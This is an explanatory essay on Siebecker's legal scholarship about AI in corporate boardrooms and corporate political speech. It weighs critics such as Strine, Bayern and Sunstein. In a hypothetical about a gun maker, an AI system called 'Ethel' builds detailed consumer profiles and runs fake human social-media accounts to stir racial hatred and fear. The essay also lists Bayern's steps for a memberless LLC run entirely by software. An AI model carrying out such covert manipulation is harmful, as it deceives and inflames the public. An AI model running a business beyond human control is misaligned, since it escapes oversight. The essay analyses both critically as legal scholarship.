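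People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Siebecker bases his behavioral argument on a 1998 article by Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, which discusses this bias in negligence cases. So the research he uses to question directors' judgment also supports the business judgment rule.

The safe harbors are a reasonable answer to this, because a court would look at what the board did and recorded before the scandal. But boards might produce the records without thinking much about the tools. Montagnani and Passador (2026) see a similar risk in the European Union's AI Act, whose required procedures could turn directors' oversight into a formality.

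### Opaque systems and quantum computers

A board that buys an AI monitoring tool also has to monitor the tool. Siebecker accepts that AI systems can be opaque, biased and insecure, and that directors may be tempted to defer to systems they do not fully understand. He treats these problems as reasons to oversee the technology carefully, not to avoid it. But directors who used to accept whatever the chief executive said may accept an AI system's risk scores just as readily.

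Other writers put more emphasis on whether directors understand their tools. A January 2026 post on a University of Oxford law blog proposes a duty of "AI due care," under which directors would need to know what to ask about the technology and how to interpret the answers, but not how to write code. Montagnani and Passador argue that courts have less reason to defer to directors who rely on systems they can neither understand nor properly question. Langenbucher (2024) argues more generally in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that legal rules are based on the assumption that they regulate human behavior, which may not hold when AI shapes people's decisions. A duty to use AI would therefore need some minimum standard of understanding, and Siebecker's requirement of a good-faith effort to understand is a fairly loose one.

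The quantum computing part of his proposal is much further from practical use. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in a reasonable time. Siebecker expects them to help boards simulate complicated strategies once the technology is commercially viable.

PwC's *Why today's boards can't ignore quantum* (2026) says that quantum technology is still in its early stages but advancing quickly. The NACD, an American association of company directors, asks boards in its *Quantum Computing Discussion Guide* to prepare for quantum computers that could break the encryption protecting company data. This threat is a reason for directors to oversee quantum risk now, but it does not give them a quantum tool to use.

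The AI part of the proposal does not depend on the quantum part. Siebecker's examples of existing tools are IBM's Financial Crimes Insight for Alert Triage and an Oracle service for calibrating risk scenarios. Both mainly help financial firms detect money laundering, the kind of problem at issue in Stone. They show that useful software exists for some compliance departments, but not that every board has an equivalent.

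### Leo Strine's alternative

The invented example counted only the company's own losses. If the scandal did $100 million of harm but the company had to pay only $20 million of it, the tool would save the company just $600,000 a year, and a board comparing costs and benefits would turn it down. Siebecker could reply that many shareholders care about harm to other people, but the board would need evidence that its own shareholders cared enough to pay the difference.

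Leo Strine's *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) addresses this problem through outside regulation. Strine, who wrote the Marchand opinion as Delaware's chief justice, points out that shareholders have often kept their profits from products, such as asbestos, whose makers never paid for all the harm they caused. He leans toward making companies strictly liable at first when their AI harms people, so victims would not have to prove fault. Companies could not defend themselves by saying they didn't know how the AI worked. In the example, the company would bear the full $100 million, and the tool would be worth buying.

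Strine also advises directors to ask how their company uses AI to make money and to see the important systems at work. A bank's directors, for instance, should look at its loan-screening software from both the loan officer's and the customer's side. He wants boards to have a committee for the main risks of their industry, because audit committees are already busy with financial matters and their members are chosen for financial expertise.

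Like Siebecker, Strine thinks directors should use AI to check their own thinking, without deferring to it blindly. He suggests that AI might have revealed that opioid sales were growing faster than the medical problems that could justify them. But he presents using AI this way as good practice, not as a new test for liability. He also takes a simpler lesson from Enron, which had supposedly protected itself against a fall in its share price by using entities funded almost entirely with its own shares. Strine says a board that had asked for a clear explanation would have seen that this was no protection.

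### Reception

No court appears to have adopted either of Siebecker's proposals. Strine's article appeared in the same journal as Siebecker's 2019 article but does not cite it. In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (2025), Helleringer and Möslein present a related idea, that AI may change how much and what kind of information directors should gather. Siebecker's account of VITAL relies partly on an earlier blog post by Möslein. The similarity suggests that the idea has support beyond Siebecker, but it is not evidence that he influenced Helleringer and Möslein.

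Lawyers' advice on existing duties is more modest. In *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), Fenwick, an American law firm, advises boards to set up and monitor systems for governing AI, particularly where it is a mission-critical risk. This applies the reasoning of Marchand to a company's own AI, whereas Siebecker thinks boards may have to use AI to monitor everything else. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* says the details of directors' AI duties are unsettled and that companies' liability for harm caused by algorithms will probably help define them.

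## AI and the political rights of corporations

Siebecker wants boards to use more AI, but he thinks companies' use of AI is a reason to cut back their political rights. He first argued this in 2022, building on his earlier objections to Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations.

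### Citizens United and undisclosed spending

During the 2008 primaries, Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer cable viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton. Federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government may not limit independent political spending (spending not coordinated with a candidate) just because the spender is a corporation. The Court left in place the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates, so Anschuetz goes too far in writing that companies may now give campaigns unrestricted amounts.

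Siebecker reads the decision as one about corporate personhood, the treatment of a corporation as a legal person that may hold constitutional rights. The majority relied at least as much on the ideas that corporations are associations of citizens and that voters are entitled to hear arguments no matter who makes them. Both ideas pose problems for his later argument.

The majority also expected shareholders to keep political spending in check. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that companies would disclose it promptly and shareholders could correct abuses "through the procedures of corporate democracy." But disclosure has large gaps. Super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money for independent spending, must name their donors, but trade associations usually don't have to, so a company can pay one to campaign for it without being named. Beginning in late 2015, Congress used spending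 bills to stop the SEC from requiring listed companies to disclose their political spending.

In *Political Insider Trading* (2017), Siebecker proposed closing the gaps through directors' duties. An insider who trades on secret company information uses company property for personal gain. Siebecker thinks managers who secretly spend company money on politics do much the same. Insiders must disclose what they know or abstain from trading. He would similarly require managers to disclose the amount and target of political spending or abstain from politics. He argues that such a rule would not violate companies' free speech rights. He made the case again in a blog post in June 2023.

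The comparison to insider trading works well for a chief executive who spends the company's money on a personal cause. It is weaker when the spending is meant to raise profits, which Siebecker says is the usual aim, because shareholders could then gain too. But shareholders cannot judge whether the money was well spent if they do not know it was spent, so there is a good case for disclosure even if "insider trading" is too strong a name for the offense.

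### The argument of 2022

Siebecker published *The Incompatibility of Artificial Intelligence and Citizens United* in the Ohio State Law Journal in 2022, and summarized it the next year in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech*. The argument has three premises:

1. Companies take part in politics mainly to make money.
2. AI lets them shape people's political views one person at a time, without those people noticing.
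3. AI increasingly decides what companies say and do, and software may come to own and run some companies by itself.

He concludes that granting such companies the same political speech rights as people gives machines political power, which is "incompatible with maintaining human sovereignty." He wants to curtail those rights but does not say in the summary how far.

His main example is an invented firearms maker, Fun Guns Corporation, whose sales have fallen because of legal restrictions on advertising guns online. It hires consultants who use an AI system called Ethel, which predicts that sales will rise if more people believe in racism and nationalism, distrust the media and fear the government.

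Ethel collects all the records it can find of consumers' online activity and builds a profile of each person that includes race, religion, sexual orientation, wealth, political leanings and past purchases. It then creates fake people on social media who look and sound human. They win consumers' trust and stir up racial hatred and fear of the police, but never try to sell a gun.

The example mostly supports the second premise. It also illustrates the first, since Fun Guns wants sales and has no political goal of its own. It gives little support to the third because, although Ethel chooses the strategy, people at Fun Guns hired the consultants and could end the contract.

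Siebecker says the story is fairly close to what companies already do. He cites reporting on people who bought guns out of fear, a report on the National Rifle Association's messaging, and a rise in gun makers' share prices after mass shootings. This evidence suggests that fear leads people to buy guns and that the association may know it, but it doesn't show a manufacturer secretly spreading fear to raise its sales.

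Cost is also a reason to doubt that a single manufacturer would do it. Suppose the campaign costs $10 million and raises the whole industry's profits by $40 million. A company with a tenth of the market would gain about $4 million and so lose $6 million. Only a company with more than a quarter of the market would profit, unless Ethel could find people likely to buy its client's brand. A trade association that shares the cost among its members is a more likely customer for Ethel, and such associations can often keep their donors secret.

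His evidence on AI in politics has a similar gap. The examples mostly involve candidates' campaigns or a foreign influence operation, which would continue unchanged if American companies lost some of their speech rights. He cites Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake accounts before the 2016 election. Anschuetz adds a McAfee survey in which 63 percent of people said they had seen a political deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording) in the 60 days before the 2024 election. Nearly half of those said it had some influence on their vote. The survey has smaller problems too, since McAfee sells security software and people are poor judges of what changed their vote.

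Companies pay for newer campaign tools. Schneier notes in *Entries Tagged "democracy"* that a political committee sponsored by Uber had spent more than $1 million in 2026 on Prompt.io, a service for texting voters. This is good evidence for the first premise but weaker evidence for the second, because the spending was visible enough for Schneier to report it.

The remedy may also fail to reach the wrongdoer. If one rich man owned Fun Guns, he could hire Ethel with his own money and rely on his own right to free speech. Ethel's campaign is objectionable because it is deceptive, and it would be just as deceptive whoever paid for it.

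### Companies that software owns

The third premise is the most unusual. Its strongest version is that software can own and operate a business without human oversight, a claim for which Siebecker cites two American law professors, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki. He calls such a business an algorithmic entity.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to create one from an LLC, whose owners are called members:

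1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property the program needs.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue. The program does not have to be very intelligent. Bayern suggests that a simple cloud-computing broker would be enough, though it would need a way to get a lawyer if somebody sued it, perhaps by having one on retainer from the start.

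The legal dispute is mostly about the last step. Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, says courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. Bayern replies that the statutes allow it and that courts would find it hard to stop. He also suggests a way around the problem, in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Corporate law stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. The method needs to work in only one state, because other states normally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

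In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki agreed that the law permits such companies and was alarmed by it. He expected criminals to be among the first to benefit, and pointed out that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that the "survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

No court appears to have ruled on a company set up this way, and no well-documented example of one doing business exists. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed software to manage a special type of LLC, but these companies normally have human members. This is a serious reading of the statutes, but nobody has properly tested it, so Siebecker overstates the legal position when he writes in the 2023 post that AI entities "can now own and operate" their own ventures.

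Even if the route works, it does not give software political rights. Bayern says that constitutional rights have "nothing to do with" his argument, which concerns only basic capacities such as owning property. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), a religious freedom case, the Supreme Court said that the purpose of giving corporations rights is to protect the people connected with them. An LLC with no members is not an association of citizens, so a court could also deny it political speech rights while leaving Citizens United intact.

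That would not satisfy Siebecker, who also worries about ordinary companies whose managers leave more and more to AI. But it is hard to say how much AI would be too much. Anschuetz reports that 97 percent of large corporations use it. If any use were too much, nearly every large company would lose rights, including newspaper publishers. If the limit applied only when no human approved the message, a company could avoid it by having an employee click "approve." Siebecker's summaries include no test between these extremes.

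### The rights of listeners

A court that accepted all three premises would still have to consider the people who hear what a company says. In *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski argue that the First Amendment may protect speech even by a machine that can think, if anyone ever builds one. They argue this because, in American free speech law, courts and scholars increasingly focus on the value of speech to listeners and on limiting the government's power, and neither concern requires a human speaker. They accept that the result may seem odd or even dangerous, but attribute it to free speech law rather than the technology.

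Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, takes a similar but more cautious position. In his view, a law banning AI systems from criticizing the president would be unconstitutional because the government would be suppressing a viewpoint that people might want to hear. He leaves open whether AI itself has any rights, and says courts have yet to settle whether people have a right to receive speech from AI. Speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as false advertising, libel or extortion, remains unprotected when it comes from AI.

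Other scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI speech in general. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with speech rights is communicating when a system such as ChatGPT produces text, so safety laws may limit its output. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, relies on the right to receive information, and adds that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Salib's view would help Siebecker only in part, because someone with speech rights is communicating when a company's managers adopt an AI system's message as their own.

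The listener argument undercuts the importance Siebecker gives to personhood. If a voter has a right to hear a company's case against a new tax, it matters less whether the company is a person, or whether software wrote the advertisement. Siebecker does not answer this point directly in his 2023 post or his later posts on the subject. His closest reply is the claim that companies can use AI to manipulate opinion in ways that people cannot detect or counter.

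That reply is reasonable in the case of Fun Guns. Listeners who think they are talking to a neighbor cannot easily judge what they hear, so protecting Ethel's fake people does not help them. Massaro and colleagues allow for this, since they want free speech law to account for the harm speech can do to listeners as well as its value. But the reply supports a law against the deception, not a general cut in companies' rights. A narrow California law of this kind, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It might well cover Ethel, though the company could argue that its fake people never offered anything for sale.

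Companies' political spending could also be limited through corporate law. The Regulatory Review's *State-Based Restrictions on Corporate Political Speech* describes an argument by a scholar named Bunting that Delaware corporations have no default power to engage in purely political speech, so a shareholder might sue to stop it. Bunting doubts the suit would succeed, because courts accept a company's word that its spending serves a business purpose. Success is even less likely under Siebecker's first premise, that companies enter politics to make money, because making money is a business purpose.

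### A duty of discourse

By 2024 Siebecker was putting more weight on changing how companies make decisions. In *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation* (2024), he argued that courts should interpret directors' and officers' duties through his discourse theory of the firm, which involves a continuing dialogue between managers and the people a company affects. He told Anschuetz that this "duty of discourse" was a small addition to existing duties, requiring managers to "just continually engage."

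He chose this route for practical reasons. In *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he doubted that the AI companies' voluntary promises to President Biden would last, and he saw no comprehensive legislation coming. Courts can reinterpret directors' duties without waiting for Congress or overruling *Citizens United*.

Siebecker thinks AI would make the duty easier to perform, because it can sort through huge numbers of comments and open new ways of talking to shareholders. He also repeats his older argument that dialogue inside companies helps people keep their faith in democracy outside them, and he told Anschuetz, "It will save democracy."

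To test this claim, suppose the directors of Fun Guns ask shareholders about Ethel's campaign, and most want the profits. If the duty protects only shareholders, the directors have met it and may go ahead. If it also covers consumers, the directors must tell them about the campaign, which will probably then fail because it works only while people believe the fake accounts are real. So most of the benefit would come from disclosure, which Siebecker had already proposed in a simpler form in 2017.

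Shareholders are also a poor substitute for voters. They vote by the share, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold. Their influence also depends on rules that can change. Common Dreams' *Trump Administration's Efforts to Strip Shareholder Rights Makes the Miserable Citizens United Impacts Even Worse* accuses the administration of stopping shareholders from holding companies to account for political spending, the safeguard Kennedy had relied on. A court-enforced duty might partly make up for this, but shareholders would have to find out about the spending before they could sue.

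The duty could not address many of the threats Siebecker describes. It would not bind a candidate's campaign, a foreign government or a rich individual. It also would not work on an algorithmic entity with no members, which would have no shareholders to consult and no human managers to consult them. The duty might make some large companies more careful and more honest about politics, which would be worthwhile, but it is very unlikely to save democracy.

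### Eight principles

Siebecker's other article of 2024, *Reconceiving Corporate Rights and Regulation in the AI Era*, is broader. He argues that directors cannot properly account for decisions made by systems they do not understand, and that companies could use the confusion to escape blame. He calls for a mix of legislation, regulation and changes to judge-made law, guided by eight principles. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) explains them, and most would make little difference to Fun Guns:

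| Principle | What Siebecker wants | Likely effect on Fun Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI use | Company guidelines, regular audits and action against bias | Some, if auditors examine political messages |
| Human autonomy | People make significant decisions, and companies guard against manipulating consumers' or voters' views | Rules out the campaign |
| Transparency and accountability | Companies disclose their AI uses, data and safeguards, with internal audits and outside oversight | Could expose the campaign |
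| Adaptability | Flexible principles and "sandboxes," where companies test new uses under controlled conditions | Little |
| Innovation | Research grants, tax benefits and partnerships with industry | None |
| Privacy and data rights | Strict rules on personal data, modeled partly on the European Union's | Makes the profiles harder to build |
| Stakeholder engagement | Companies consult workers, consumers, regulators and communities, perhaps through advisory committees | Little, unless the committee learns of the campaign |
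| International cooperation | Shared standards across countries | Little |

Few people would object to any of these principles, partly because they are so general. Siebecker does not rank them in the post, although they can conflict. For example, a company that wants to experiment quickly may not want to disclose its data or wait for an advisory committee. The principle that would do most to stop Ethel would also need a law with penalties to enforce it, and a broad ban on political manipulation would face free speech objections based on listeners' rights. Perhaps for this reason, he repeats in the post that restricting corporations' constitutional rights "seems essential," particularly for political speech.

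### The hope of 2019 and the alarm of 2022

Apart from the Cardozo article, the two most recent pieces listed in Siebecker's 2025 CV are more about governance than politics. His 2025 essay for Just Security was one of seven articles in its series *Governing the Quantum Revolution*, which the National Science Foundation supported. The essay is about directors' duties and does not discuss political speech, but Siebecker suggests that boards may need to consider environmental and social information, including "stakeholder sentiment data," to serve their shareholders properly.

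The other is a chapter, "Corporate Governance in the Algorithmic Era," which Siebecker listed as forthcoming in a volume called *Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The book is probably *The Elgar Companion to Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which has nearly the same subtitle and is now listed for sale by Pbookshop, but it is not certain that his chapter is in it.

Ethel, too, collects data on what people feel and want. In 2019 Siebecker hoped that boards would use AI to learn what people care about. In 2022 he feared that companies would use the same knowledge to manipulate them. These views are consistent, since he had already allowed for both uses in his 2019 article. In his 2024 article on discourse, he combines them by asking managers to use the tools to listen to people rather than manipulate them.

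Siebecker's writings are harder to reconcile on how much influence AI should have inside a company. In his 2019 and 2026 proposals, he encourages directors to consult AI systems and take their warnings seriously. In his 2022 article, he counts heavy AI influence over a company's decisions as a reason to reduce its speech rights. A board that closely followed his advice on oversight might therefore weaken its company's claim to those rights. Siebecker could respond by distinguishing software that informs directors from software that decides for them, and his principle of human autonomy suggests that he would. That distinction is clear for an LLC with no members, but much less clear for a board that nearly always follows its software's recommendations.
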